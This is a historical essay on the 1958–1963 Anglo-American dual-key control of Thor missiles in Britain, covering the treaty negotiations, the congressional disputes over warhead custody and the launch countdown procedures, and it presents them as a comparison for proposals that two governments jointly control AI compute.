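# Dual-key control of Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–1963, and joint government control of AI compute

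## The 1958 agreement and the missiles it brought to Britain

Thor was an American liquid-fuelled ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton nuclear warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 1958 the United States began delivering Thors to Britain under the code name Project Emily, and the force eventually grew to 60 missiles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) owned and operated the missiles, while American officers kept charge of the warheads. An armed launch needed two physical keys, one held by an officer of each country, so the arrangement is usually called dual key. The last missiles left service in August 1963.

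Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give two governments similar joint control over AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. A large cluster would run a given workload only after both governments had approved it. Thor is a useful comparison because Britain and the United States operated their system of joint control for about four years, including during the Cuban missile crisis. Each government's power to refuse the other came largely from the agreement they reached in 1957 and 1958.

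### Suez and Bermuda

Britain and the United States had worked together on intermediate-range ballistic missiles (IRBMs) in the early 1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration then favoured two American designs, Thor and Jupiter, as the historians Twigge and Scott recount in *The Other Other Missiles of October*. Neither missile could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so both needed a host country. In July 1956 American officials informally approached Britain about putting some on existing American bases there.

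The Suez crisis interrupted the talks. In the autumn of 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal, and American pressure forced the British to stop. Afterwards Thor offered a way to mend British-American relations. The Air Ministry was less keen, because its officials doubted the missile and feared that accepting it would endanger Blue Streak, Britain's own ballistic missile, then in development.

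American officials disagreed about how much control to give away. At the end of January 1957 Duncan Sandys, the new Minister of Defence, came to Washington for talks, and British officials produced a draft agreement that they hoped both sides would initial the next day. The US Air Force official chairing the meeting assured them that the offer came with no political conditions. The State Department's representative, Martin (1957), recorded his objection in *Memorandum for the Files by the Alternate Permanent Representative*. He wrote that after Suez the Americans might want to consider whether to give the British a "completely free hand" with so powerful a weapon. He thought the offer was probably the largest step towards reconciliation that the United States could take, so he wanted Eisenhower and the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, to discuss their wider policies first. After seeing the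 British draft, Eisenhower refused to let anyone commit the United States before he met Macmillan in Bermuda in March.

Martin also noted a discussion of the missiles' purpose. The Air Force official wanted to place some experimental models in the summer of 1958. When asked how accurate they would be, he conceded that their military value was quite doubtful and said he supposed the State Department wanted them to raise morale and increase the apparent threat. The senior State Department official in the room had not heard of this purpose before.

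A newsreel script, Learning on Screen's *Bermuda Meeting* (1957), called the Bermuda conference the first top-level meeting between Britain and the United States since Suez. In *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Following the Bermuda Conference*, Eisenhower and Macmillan (1957) announced, as the last of eleven points annexed to their communiqué, an agreement in principle that the United States would make "certain guided missiles" available to British forces. They did not name the missile, give a number, or mention warheads or who would decide to fire.

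Members of Parliament noticed the gaps. In April, George Wigg asked why the Prime Minister had accepted missiles that were not yet in operational production. Macmillan answered, "Because it is the quickest way of getting them," according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. Five days later, Denis Healey asked whether the United States might also operate its own missiles from British territory. Macmillan replied that the only agreement so far concerned missiles for British forces (Hansard, 1957). His answer was accurate, but it did not rule out American-operated missiles in the future.

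### Sputnik and the British price

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used a modified version of the same rocket to put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States had no intercontinental missile in service. Basing shorter-range missiles in Europe was the quickest response available, so American interest in the British sites grew. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records a White House meeting on 22 October at which one participant said it was time to close the missile agreement with Britain and then extend it to other countries. He was also worried about the alliances, saying that the allies felt more and more dependent on nuclear weapons yet "remote from the decisions regarding these weapons".

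Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote home that with luck and judgement his government should be able to turn Sputnik to its "special advantage", a remark that Twigge and Scott found in the archives. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 10 October suggesting that the two countries pool their efforts. Betts (2014), in *Nuclear Belief Systems and Individual Policy-Makers*, a thesis on Sandys and British nuclear policy, writes that Macmillan wanted above all the repeal of the McMahon Act, the American law of 1946 that restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets with allies. The list of requests that he took to Washington later that month also covered fissile material and information on designing ballistic missiles, and included a recommendation that he accept Thor sites in Britain. His advisers thought that if he could get Thor with "the 'strings' off", Britain might turn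 Blue Streak into a joint programme to build something better.

Thor was partly a means to other ends. In July Macmillan had told his Defence Committee that Britain should control enough nuclear weapons, and the means of delivering them, to make an independent deterrent. Thor did not meet that standard because its warheads stayed in American hands, and that never changed. Britain did get an early missile force and a better claim on American nuclear knowledge, while the United States got launch sites within range of the Soviet Union, which it could not have had without a host country.

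Thor had critics in both countries. American critics attacked the weapon itself. *The New Republic* called it unreliable and slow to launch, and Robert Albrook, writing in *The Reporter*, compared missiles in Europe to the fleet tied up at Pearl Harbor. In Britain the argument was about control, and the Labour opposition pressed ministers on how much they knew about American nuclear operations from British soil and what say they had in them. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, protested against Thor.

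### How the keys entered the draft

Under this pressure the British government asked for further safeguards, including a separate paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any missiles that might go to American bases after the RAF had received its first four squadrons. This was the case Healey had asked about. The request did not concern the 60 Thors that the RAF came to operate, so the phrase cannot support the claim that the British key was meant for show. Twigge and Scott take the words from a cable to the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, whose file number suggests a date of 5 December 1957, so the wording may be an American diplomat's paraphrase of what the British wanted. The cable does suggest that ministers under attack at home would have valued even the appearance of physical control.

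In late January 1958 negotiators produced a draft technical agreement that seemed to meet most of the British demands. For the first time, it included a two-key procedure that would give each government physical control over a launch. The draft also tied the operational use of the missiles to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command for long-range nuclear forces, and so kept them outside the control of NATO's supreme commander in Europe. The Jupiter missiles that later went to Italy and Turkey, by contrast, were under NATO command. It is not clear from Twigge and Scott's account whose idea the two keys were.

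On 16 February, two days before the expected signing, Macmillan asked Eisenhower for changes. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, he wrote that people in Parliament and the country would go over every word, and that he wanted as much support as he could get. He proposed new wording for three paragraphs. He feared that the one on joint decision, which required both governments to decide on a launch, would lead readers to think the missiles would be fired automatically if any ally came under attack. He wanted to remove the word "indefinitely" from the paragraph on duration because his critics would use it against him. He also wanted the paragraph on crews to state simply that British personnel would man and operate the missiles, without the draft's provision for American crews to take the first squadron if the RAF had not finished training. Dulles and the Defense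 Secretary, Neil McElroy, preferred the American version of the paragraph on joint decision, but advised Eisenhower to accept the British one because it kept the reference to the North Atlantic Treaty that they needed. All three changes went into the final agreement.

The change about crews hid the fact that the two leaders had not settled who would man the first squadron. Macmillan admitted that the RAF might not be ready in time and proposed to deal with that "quietly between ourselves" if it happened. He warned that there would be "hell to pay" if any official mentioned American crews in public. Eisenhower replied on the day of signature, in a message that Dulles (1958) sent as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in London. He promised to do his best to keep his officials quiet, but wrote that his military still expected Americans to man the first squadron initially.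 He called the question of manning "largely a technicality", because both governments would share operational control whoever sat at the consoles. It was more than a technicality to Macmillan, because British voters could picture a British crew more easily than a clause about joint decision.

### The terms of the memorandum

On 22 February 1958 Caccia and Christian Herter, the American under-secretary of state, exchanged notes in Washington, and the agreement took effect the same day. It consists of two short letters and a ten-paragraph memorandum. The text was on public sale in Britain that April for fourpence, as the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958).

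Paragraph 1 required the United States to supply "an agreed number" of intermediate-range missiles with their specialised equipment, and to help with training. The missiles could be based only in the United Kingdom, at sites and under conditions that both governments accepted. The agreement does not mention the figure of 60 or the name Thor. Paragraph 2 obliged Britain to provide the sites and supporting facilities, which were a substantial share of the cost. During the Sandys talks a year earlier, officials had noted that the launching installations would be a considerable burden for the British. Paragraph 3 passed ownership of the missiles to Britain once the RAF could man and operate them.

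Under Macmillan's sentence on crews in paragraph 4, British personnel "will" man and operate the missiles, and the United States will train them at the earliest feasible date. Both leaders knew that the future tense left room for American crews in the meantime. Under two more paragraphs, test firings will normally take place on American ranges, or by agreement at Woomera in Australia, and American aid legislation will govern the equipment and training. Paragraph 7 covers joint decision. Paragraph 8 keeps the warheads in American custody, and paragraph 9 places the arrangement under the North Atlantic Treaty and an earlier defence agreement of 1950.

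The ten published paragraphs state that a launch needed a joint decision, but they don't mention keys or explain how either government could enforce that requirement. Technical papers, including an agreement between the two air forces dated 26 June 1958, set out the physical arrangements, which kept changing after the politicians had signed. The published text also did not include the extra paragraph on missiles at American bases.

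Paragraph 10 covers revision and termination. The two governments could revise the agreement at any time if both consented. Otherwise it would stay in force for at least five years from its date, 22 February 1958, and either government could "thereafter" end it on six months' notice. The earliest possible end was 22 February 1963 if a government could give notice before the five years were up, or 22 August 1963 if it had to wait until then. The wording permits either reading, though "thereafter be terminated" fits the first a little better, since "thereafter" applies to the termination and not to the notice.

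Twigge and Scott, however, write that the agreement was due to expire in November 1964. The published text sets no expiry date, and the agreement continues until someone ends it. November 1964 most likely marked the end of American support for the missiles. The United States was to pay for their maintenance for five years, and in May 1962 the American Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told the British that support would cease after 31 October 1964. Britain would then have had to maintain Thor at its own expense. The treaty could therefore have ended well before American support did, but neither government could lawfully withdraw on its own before February 1963. Until then, a government that disliked how things were going had to rely on its powers within the arrangement.

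### Sixty missiles on twenty sites

The RAF spread its 60 Thor missiles over twenty sites in the east of England, with three at each. Four of the sites were main bases, at Driffield in Yorkshire, Hemswell in Lincolnshire, Feltwell in Norfolk and North Luffenham in Rutland, and each had four satellite stations around it. The RAF first organised the force as four squadrons of fifteen missiles, then made each site its own squadron in 1959, which is why some accounts give four squadrons and others twenty. Most of the sites were old wartime airfields on land the government already owned, and the missiles had to travel to them by road.

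Spreading the force out also meant that British and American personnel had to work together in more places. RAF men ran every squadron, with American officers present to look after the warheads. Thor had no national control room where one British and one American officer could act for the whole force, so a joint decision made in London and Washington had to reach twenty launch sites before it took effect.

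RAF Bomber Command, which ran the force alongside Britain's nuclear bombers, declared a first operational capability in June 1959. The deployment was complete in April 1960, more than two years after the exchange of notes. The first missiles left service in January 1963, so the full force of 60 existed for less than three years.

### Why Britain gave Thor up

By 1961 the Air Council, the body that directed the RAF, was considering whether to keep Thor beyond the planned date. This was awkward because in 1960 the government, with the Air Ministry's agreement, had cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon after concluding that it was good only for a first strike. A missile that sits in a known place and takes time to launch will probably not survive an attack, so it is useful mainly to a government that fires first. Britain wanted a second-strike weapon, one that could survive an attack and still hit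 back. Thor stood above ground at fixed sites and took about 15 minutes to launch. The Air Council recorded in its minutes that the case for keeping Thor was "almost exactly the converse" of the case for cancelling Blue Streak.

Labour had drawn the same conclusion about Thor and opposed it as a first-strike weapon. The RAF could have answered that it would launch on warning, while Soviet missiles were still in flight, but Twigge and Scott judge that proposing to extend the deployment on that basis would have caused a political outcry. In April 1962 the Chief of the Air Staff told the Air Council that trying to keep Thor would almost certainly bring a concerted attempt to cut the rest of the deterrent. For the RAF, the rest of the deterrent was its bombers, which it was unwilling to risk to keep Thor.

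The Defence Committee took the final decision in July 1962. Peter Thorneycroft, by then Minister of Defence, argued that Thor was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent" and could "never be a satisfactory second strike weapon". It also required many men and a good deal of money. His first reason follows from the 1958 terms. Joint control had made Thor less valuable to the British government, because a weapon it could not fire alone did little for its claim to an independent deterrent. But dual control may not have been the only reason the deployment ended. The missile was also vulnerable and expensive, and American support was due to end on a set date.

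The British government told the Americans and then the public in August 1962 that Thor would be withdrawn, shortly before the Soviet missiles sailed for Cuba. After the missile crisis, the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, asked for a delay until at least April 1964, arguing that Thor had proved how quickly it could be made ready, but he did not get one. The Driffield group was withdrawn first, in January 1963, before the treaty's five-year term ended. This did not breach the treaty, because paragraph 10 allowed changes by agreement at any time. The last missiles left their stations in August 1963.

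### Three meanings of "veto"

Twigge and Scott write that the dual key gave each government a "physical veto" over the launch of a missile. The word "physical" matters because people use "veto" for at least three different things, and a government can have one without the others.

Paragraph 7 gave each government a right of consent over Thor, which was a promise that the missiles would not be launched without its agreement. This right did not depend on the physical keys. A government that ignored it would have broken its promise, but the promise alone could not have prevented a launch. A duty to consult is weaker, because it only requires a government to ask or inform its partner before acting, and the government may then go ahead even if the partner objects.

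A physical veto is the ability to stop an act by withholding something it needs, such as a key, a component or a trained person. Its attraction is that it does not depend on the other side's good faith. Its strength depends on whether the key works as its owner believes and whether the people present could manage without it. It also covers only the machine that needs the key. A British officer who withheld his key could stop the Thors at his own site, but not an American bomber.

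A government has the political ability to refuse if it can bear the consequences of refusing. Caccia, who had signed the 1958 notes, was running the Foreign Office by October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy seemed close to attacking the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Caccia advised against asking Kennedy for more time. He argued that the request would come too late to change anything, and that Kennedy would conclude that Britain "had wanted to chicken out", which would do lasting damage to relations. Fear of such damage could also have influenced a Prime Minister deciding whether to let a British officer turn his key, although Caccia's advice was not about launching Thor.

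## Ownership, custody and operational control

Britain owned the Thor missiles and the United States owned their warheads. The 1958 agreement kept the two legally separate even after technicians had joined them. Ownership here means legal title. Custody is legal and physical charge of the warhead, which includes storing, guarding and maintaining it and deciding who may get near it. Operational control is the authority to man the missile, make it ready and fire it, within the limits of the agreement.

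Britain owned the missiles and had operational control of them, but ownership passed from the United States only once the RAF could man and operate them. The first missiles arrived in August 1958, and the first unit passed to Bomber Command at Feltwell in June 1959, according to a short history by Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Going by the wording of paragraph 3, the earliest missiles probably remained American property for most of a year after they arrived.

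The RAF needed time to learn the work that paragraph 4 gave it. In May 1959 RAF officers came to the Pentagon to discuss when the two air forces could call the missiles operational. Swihart (1959), a State Department official who attended, recorded in *Operational Status of THORS* a general agreement that British personnel, American personnel and the contractors could launch the missiles together, but that the British could not yet launch them alone. The RAF had no up-to-date firing manuals, and its officers had no overall picture of the training their own men had received. Bomber Command declared its first operational capability a month after the meeting.

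The United States kept everything to do with the warheads. In the text that the UK Government published, paragraph 8 excludes the warheads from every mention of missiles in the agreement, and leaves them in "full United States ownership, custody and control". While warhead and missile sat in separate buildings, nobody had to ask how American control of the one fitted with British operation of the other. (Eisenhower used "operational control" more loosely when he told Macmillan that both governments would share it. He meant the decision to fire.)

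### The American law on custody

The "United States law" mentioned in paragraph 8 had grown out of an argument among Americans over who should hold nuclear weapons. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act, Congress gave custody to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces objected that they needed the weapons close to the units that would use them. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), traces the dispute over fourteen years, until the Defense Department gained full custody of the weapons at military storage sites in 1959. The American services had only just won the right to hold such weapons themselves when they took charge of Thor's warheads in Britain.

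Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Section 92 prohibited anyone, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. The Act also redefined "atomic weapon", which apparently allowed officials to treat a warhead separately from its missile when they transferred ownership or secret information. The Pentagon's historians call this change "somewhat obscure", but the Thor agreement relied on it, because Britain could hardly have owned the missiles if the law had counted missile and warhead as one weapon.

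After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration asked Congress to loosen the Act again so it could share weapon designs, non-nuclear parts and nuclear material with allies. Defense Department witnesses assured the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses, that custody of the nuclear components would be "maintained and protected separate from the carrying vehicle", meaning the aircraft or missile. The committee repeated the substance of this assurance to the rest of Congress, which passed the amendments in the summer of 1958.

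The witnesses' assurance went further than section 92, which prohibited foreign possession. They had promised that the warheads would be kept physically separate from the missiles. Putting a warhead on a British missile would plainly break that promise, but it would break the law only if it gave Britain possession of the warhead.

Officials also had a working test of custody for weapons that supported allied forces. American control had to be strict enough that "it would take an act of force" to get a weapon, or information about it, without authorization. The test does not specify how much force it should take or how many guards there should be.

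### The custodial detachments

American custodial detachments lived and worked alongside the allied units they supported. Under the general rules for NATO countries, American personnel guarded the weapons at close quarters, inspected them and maintained them. The host country provided the storage buildings, housed the Americans and protected the site against enemy attack and sabotage. Only American authorities could release a weapon.

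Thor was outside NATO's command, but the two countries divided the work in much the same way. An American authentication officer at the launch site verified American orders and held the American key, which armed the warhead. The Defense Department later told Congress that several steps before a launch required the custodial detachment's knowledge and participation.

American custody made it harder for the RAF to learn to operate its own weapon. At the Pentagon briefing, its officers said they wanted to rehearse with dummy warheads but did not know "who literally does what to what" when the real ones arrived. After the meeting, an American general told Swihart that the British had not raised their real worry, that British regulations did not allow them to move nuclear warheads by road. Another general added that the RAF was trying to keep this from the Prime Minister. Both remarks are American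 gossip, so they are weak evidence of what the RAF was hiding. But such a ban would have been a serious problem, because the first plan for Thor required the warheads to travel by road in a crisis.

### Fifty-seven hours or fifteen minutes

Under that plan the Americans would store the warheads centrally and send them out to the missiles only when the international situation worsened. This suited American law because a warhead in an American store was clearly in American custody. Twigge and Scott found British estimates of how long it would take to make a missile ready: 57 hours if its warhead started from Lakenheath, an American air base in Suffolk, 24 hours if the Americans kept the warheads at the four main Thor bases, and 15 minutes if the warhead was already on the missile.

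Senator Stuart Symington heard the details during a visit to Britain and was so dissatisfied that he threatened to complain to Congress. The Air Ministry also wanted the warheads fitted, but ministers hesitated, partly because they worried that lightning might strike an armed missile and set off an explosion. British and American officials discussed the risk in August 1959 and thought it "so remote as to justify disregarding it", but the concern still caused delay.

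The most influential argument came from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed intelligence for the British government. It expected only 24 hours' strategic warning of a heavy Soviet attack. Warheads from Lakenheath would have been ready 33 hours too late. Warheads from the main bases would have been ready just as the attack arrived, but only if the government had ordered them out as soon as it received the warning. Ordering them out would also have been a visible step towards war when ministers might have been trying to reduce tensions. In January 1960 the Secretary of State for Air told the Minister of Defence that with so little warning, Thor without its warheads fitted "would be largely valueless".

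The decision to fit the American warheads to the British missiles came in May 1960. In July a Bomber Command directive required the force to be able to react at all times within tactical warning, the period after an attack has started and before it lands. From then on the missiles carried their warheads in peacetime.

### Senator Anderson's objection

On 16 May 1960 Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee, wrote to Christian Herter, who had signed the Thor notes in 1958 and was now Secretary of State. He sent a separate letter to the Secretary of Defense. Symington had complained that the warheads were too far from the missiles, and Anderson now complained about what would follow from joining them. Twigge and Scott quote the core of his letter to Herter, which runs as follows when taken apart:

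1. The warhead is attached to a missile and has become part of it.
2. The missile is under the operational control of another country.
3. The only real control that the United States still has is possession of one of the firing keys.
4. The administration nevertheless says that the United States has exclusive custody, so it must believe that holding one key is enough for exclusive custody.
5. The ally also holds one key, so by the same reasoning the ally has exclusive custody too.

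Two governments cannot both have exclusive custody of one warhead, so something in the reasoning must be wrong. Anderson thought that holding one of two keys gave neither country exclusive custody, and he called the administration's reading of the term "strained". In his view the two countries possessed the weapon jointly, which the Act did not allow. He sent draft legislation that would have permitted joint possession if Congress approved each arrangement.

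### What the administration could answer

The Defense Department conceded part of this. It agreed that the two keys gave the two governments joint control of the missile system, as they had intended in 1958. But it denied that they shared possession of the warhead, for two reasons. The agreement between the governments forbade a launch without American consent, and the American custodian had "overriding control" of the launch itself. The department also had a practical excuse for not doing more. With other weapons the custodian could take out a vital part and lock it away, but doing this with Thor would have slowed the launch too much and might have made the system less safe. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) describes what American custodians kept back from allied crews in each case:

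| Weapon attached to its carrier | What the American custodian kept back |
|---|---|
| Honest John and Corporal, short-range ground missiles | The nuclear capsule or the arming plug |
| Nike Hercules, an air defence missile | The arming plug, the motor igniters and control of the firing console |
| Thor and Jupiter | No separate part, only a role in the steps before launch and control of the launch itself |

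The department chose the word "overriding" poorly, because either officer, American or British, could stop a launch by withholding his key. If that made American control overriding, it made British control overriding too, but this objection does not defeat Anderson's argument.

A better reply to Anderson was available, because the two keys did different things. The British key started the missile's launch sequence, and only the American key armed the warhead. Section 92 was about possessing atomic weapons, and the British key gave its holder no power over the warhead. On this reading, the fifth step of Anderson's argument fails, because a British officer with that key has no claim to custody of the warhead.

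That shows Britain did not have exclusive custody, but it is harder to show that the United States did. Being able to stop a bomb from going off is different from having custody of it. In a locked store the Americans could keep everyone else away from the warhead, but on a launcher it sat on top of a British missile that an RAF crew had to operate. The department now described its test as requiring "an act of force as well as a breach of international agreement" before anyone could get at a weapon. This counted a promise between governments as part of physical possession. Breaking such a promise may be serious, but the promise does not physically block access as a locked door does.

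Representative Chet Holifield, also on the Joint Committee, took a position between Anderson and the administration. At a hearing in February 1960, he had discussed a plan to put Genie, an American nuclear air-to-air rocket, on British fighters. He accepted that an American guard beside a loaded allied aircraft on the ground was almost as good as a guard outside a storage bunker, but said that the United States lost possession once the aircraft took off. In a letter about American weapons for British air defence, the Department of Defense had proposed "control without physical custody" under a presidential authorisation, so officials knew that control and custody could be separated. The Genie plan lapsed in the summer of 1960 for lack of money. Thor fared better under Holifield's test than under Anderson's, because the missile stayed on the ground beside its American custodian until launch.

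### What the Joint Committee found

The committee was angry about secrecy as well as custody. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, a member of its staff, complained that nobody had officially told the members about the two keys until they asked. The Defense Department classed the two-key system as secret, yet reporters toured a Thor base and published photographs of it, and pictures of an American major with his key appeared in newspapers and magazines. Ramey thought the United States had "at the most" joint custody with the warhead on the missile. He allowed that there might be good technical and military reasons for this, but believed the administration should have discussed the change with Congress before making it.

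The State Department knew little more than the committee did. It had told the Soviet government that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons stockpiled for NATO forces, and it had backed the Pentagon in answering Anderson. But its lawyers noted in February 1961 that until very recently they had not seen any details of how custody worked. In the summer of 1960 the department had sent a man to inspect typical sites, but he got no further than Paris, where General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, objected.

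The Pentagon finally sent the papers on 30 January 1961. They included a letter from the previous September telling the Joint Committee of a significant change in procedures at the Thor sites. The change was probably the fitting of the warheads. If so, the committee was officially told about four months after the decision. The lawyers concluded that once a weapon and its carrier were joined, it was "virtually impossible" to judge an arrangement without inspecting it in person.

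Holifield led a subcommittee of five that visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, and in February 1961 he sent its findings to the new President, John F. Kennedy. In his covering letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), he warned of accidents and unauthorised use under the "fictional weapons custody system now in use". In the report, the subcommittee expressed "serious doubt" that American custodians' limited possession of weapons on alert, whether on aircraft or missiles, met the requirements of section 92. It also found that the practice contradicted what the Defense Department had told Congress in 1958.

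The subcommittee wanted the administration to ask Congress openly to change the law if it meant to continue with joint possession, but it did not demand that the warheads be taken off again. It also wanted the rules on custody to appear in agreements between governments, which Congress could review, and not in technical agreements between armed services. Thor was an example of the problem, since its physical arrangements were in technical papers and not in the published agreement.

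These findings need some caution, because the committee was also defending its own powers. The State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) wrote in an appraisal that the members "found what many of them hoped to find". It listed the two-key control of Thor among the arrangements they criticised, but it also detected an assumption that Britain was the only ally with which land-based nuclear weapons could be reliable. The members' fears of coups and sabotage mostly concerned Italy and Turkey. The legal objection still applied to Thor, and it did not depend on anything the members had seen on their tour. Both sides agreed that the warheads were on the missiles and that each country had a key, but they disagreed about whether to call that custody.

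The choice of word mattered because the President could make these arrangements under existing law if the United States had exclusive custody, but needed Congress if it had joint possession. In December 1960 the outgoing administration told the committee that it did not want a law on joint possession, because such a law would limit American freedom of action. Officials therefore had a reason to keep calling the custody exclusive even as the physical basis for that claim weakened.

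### American bombs on British bombers

A second British force, the RAF's V-bombers, depended on weapons in American custody. These jets carried Britain's nuclear deterrent, and they were coming into service faster than British factories could produce bombs for them. Under Project E, which the two governments agreed in 1957, the United States supplied bombs to fill the gap. Eisenhower wrote to Macmillan that the bombs would stay on RAF airfields under American custody until the President released them in an emergency. The first V-bomber bases received them in 1958, and the RAF planned to use them for 72 aircraft, half of the V-bomber force.

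Custody was much stricter here than it later was with Thor. American personnel stored, maintained and prepared the bombs in areas that British staff could not enter. One storage area could not hold both countries' weapons, so the RAF had to keep American bombs at Marham, Waddington and Honington and its own at three other bases. When the order came, the Americans would hand over the bombs and the British would load them. The handover added ten minutes to the bombers' reaction time.

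The larger drawback was that American custody prevented dispersal. The RAF wanted to scatter its bombers over many airfields in a crisis so that one attack could not destroy them all on the ground. But American personnel had to keep charge of the American bombs at all times, and those personnel were at the main bases. As a result, neither the bombs nor the aircraft that needed them could move to the dispersal airfields, although bombers with British bombs could.

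Sandys and the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Dermot Boyle, also argued that Britain had to be able to start a nuclear war on its own, which it could not do if half of its bombers had to wait for American permission. In July 1960, the month of the Thor readiness directive, the Air Council decided to phase out the American bombs in the V-bomber force by the end of 1962. British bombs replaced them at Honington in July 1961 and at Waddington in March 1962.

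The RAF thus dealt with American custody in opposite ways in the same summer. It could wait for British weapons for its bombers and then do without the Americans. Thor had no British warhead to replace the American one, so the only way to make the missile useful was to take the warhead out of storage and accept a weaker form of custody. Valiant bombers at Marham were an exception, because they served under NATO command and kept carrying American bombs until 1965. As with Thor, keeping them ready meant taking the American weapons out of storage, and the Valiants on alert stood fuelled behind a fence with the bombs on board.

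## The dual key and the launch sequence

A Thor with its warhead fitted could launch about 15 minutes after its crew began the countdown. The crew worked from a control trailer connected to the launcher by up to 1,500 feet of cable, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. An RAF launch control officer, usually a flight lieutenant, ran the countdown and held the British key. He supervised a console operator and a team of technicians. The American authentication officer served with the same crew and held the other key.

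### Two orders for one launch

The two officers received their orders by different routes. Twigge and Scott trace the routes to the air forces' technical agreement of June 1958. The British order went from the Air Ministry to Bomber Command headquarters and then straight to the squadrons. The American order went from SAC headquarters to the 7th Air Division, SAC's organisation in Britain, and then to the same squadrons. Both orders were supposed to go out at the same time.

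The Harrington Museum's account starts the two routes one step higher, with the Prime Minister and the President. It also places both Bomber Command and the 7th Air Division at High Wycombe, in Buckinghamshire, so one attack there could have cut both channels. In case it lost its own headquarters, the RAF had arranged other routes for its messages and allowed a subordinate headquarters to take command. These measures protected only the British half of the order, and without the American half the authentication officer had no authority to turn his key.

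Each order came in code, and each officer checked the one from his own side. Twigge and Scott do not describe the codes. An officer could have used a valid code to confirm that the message came from his own chain of command, but not that the other government had agreed. He would probably have learned that only from the man beside him. The two governments' orders therefore came together in the trailer, after the leaders had made any joint decision.

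### The five phases

George Stalker, a former Thor launch control officer, described the countdown to Twigge and Scott in five phases:

1. The crew checks the equipment and the targeting data, and starts the countdown.
2. The shelter rolls back, the missile rises to the vertical, and the crew enters the targeting data.
3. The crew loads the fuel, then rechecks the target data and the missile's valves.
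4. The missile switches to its internal power source, and the crew tops up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. Authenticated launch codes arrive, the officers turn their keys and the engine starts.

Until the second phase the missile lay on its side on a trailer, under a shelter that moved on rails. A hydraulic arm then lifted it onto the launch mount. Bomber County Aviation Resource's *Thor Missile* gives the flight time as about 18 minutes, so a warhead could have reached its target a little over half an hour after the countdown began. By August 1961 crews had cut the countdown to 13 or 14 minutes. Stalker recalled that changes to the missiles in the Driffield group let crews fuel them while they were still rising, which cut it to nine minutes.

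In Stalker's list, the launch codes arrive only in the last phase, so a crew could do nearly all the work of a launch before either officer had an order to fire. Squadron Leader Colin Burch recalls in *Memories of RAF Harrington 1959 to 1963* that the squadron he commanded often ran its missiles to the end of the second phase for practice, with the shelters back and the missiles upright.

Going further required special preparations because the third phase brought in the propellants. Thor burned RP-1, a kind of kerosene, with liquid oxygen. During practice countdowns, the crew pumped liquid oxygen into the missile but diverted the kerosene to a separate tank. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 42* (2008) has a photograph of a missile at Mepal, in Cambridgeshire, with oxygen boiling off it at four minutes from launch. The missile had no fuel on board and could not have flown,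 though it looks ready to launch.

The RAF took this rule seriously. During one practice at Harrington, someone let kerosene flow into a missile that was still lying on its side. Burch writes that this was physically harmless but "a somewhat heinous offence in a political sense". The incident led to an official enquiry, and the RAF disciplined a senior non-commissioned officer. The missile went back to California, where Burch's men later launched it into the Pacific. The empty fuel tank was a safeguard that did not depend on either key.

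### Holding the countdown

The crew could pause the countdown at two points. At eight minutes before launch (T-8), the missile stood upright with its tanks empty. At two minutes (T-2), it was fuelled.

The RAF wanted these holds so that ministers could commit the missiles and the bombers at the same time. The Vice-Chief of the Air Staff explained the plan in an August 1959 letter to Sir Kenneth Cross at Bomber Command, which Twigge and Scott quote. In a crisis the V-bombers might take off on "positive control" missions, flying towards their targets but turning back unless they received a further order. Nobody could recall a Thor after launch. The plan was to bring the missiles to T-8 when the bombers took off, and some of them to T-2 if engineers found that practicable. When the government decided not to recall the bombers, it would commit the missiles as well: "It is one and the same decision."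 The bombers' flight out gave ministers time to decide, and the holds would give them some of that time for the missiles too.

A missile could hold at T-2, two minutes before launch, for only about two hours before the extremely cold liquid oxygen froze various components. The crew then had to unload the propellants and give the missile six hours to recover. Since each missile could spend only two hours in every eight at T-2, the RAF could keep at most a quarter of the force, or 15 missiles, in that state at any one time.

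An Air Ministry paper of August 1961 listed two more obstacles to a routine hold at T-2. Oxygen boiled away constantly from a fuelled missile, and the staff expected demand for it to rise 70-fold. Safety regulations also prohibited crews from fuelling a fully armed missile. By then the missiles carried their warheads all the time, so the hold would presumably have required new regulations. The hold at T-8 avoided both problems because the tanks were still empty, but it left the hazardous part of the countdown until after the decision.

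A two-hour limit could matter if London and Washington were still trying to agree when it expired. The first 15 missiles would then be unavailable for six hours, and another 15 would have to replace them. The RAF could keep up this rotation, but it could never hold the whole force at two minutes' readiness while the governments decided.

### Readiness in 1960 and 1961

Outside a countdown, readiness meant how soon a missile could be fired if the order came. The first plan, of July 1960, called for 60 per cent of the force to be on standby. Twigge and Scott report that in practice the RAF kept 40 of the 60 missiles at 30 minutes' readiness, slightly more than the target. Another ten could be available within six hours and the rest within 24 to 48 hours. On an alert, the squadrons were to bring as many missiles as possible to 15 minutes' readiness and prepare to start the countdown at once.

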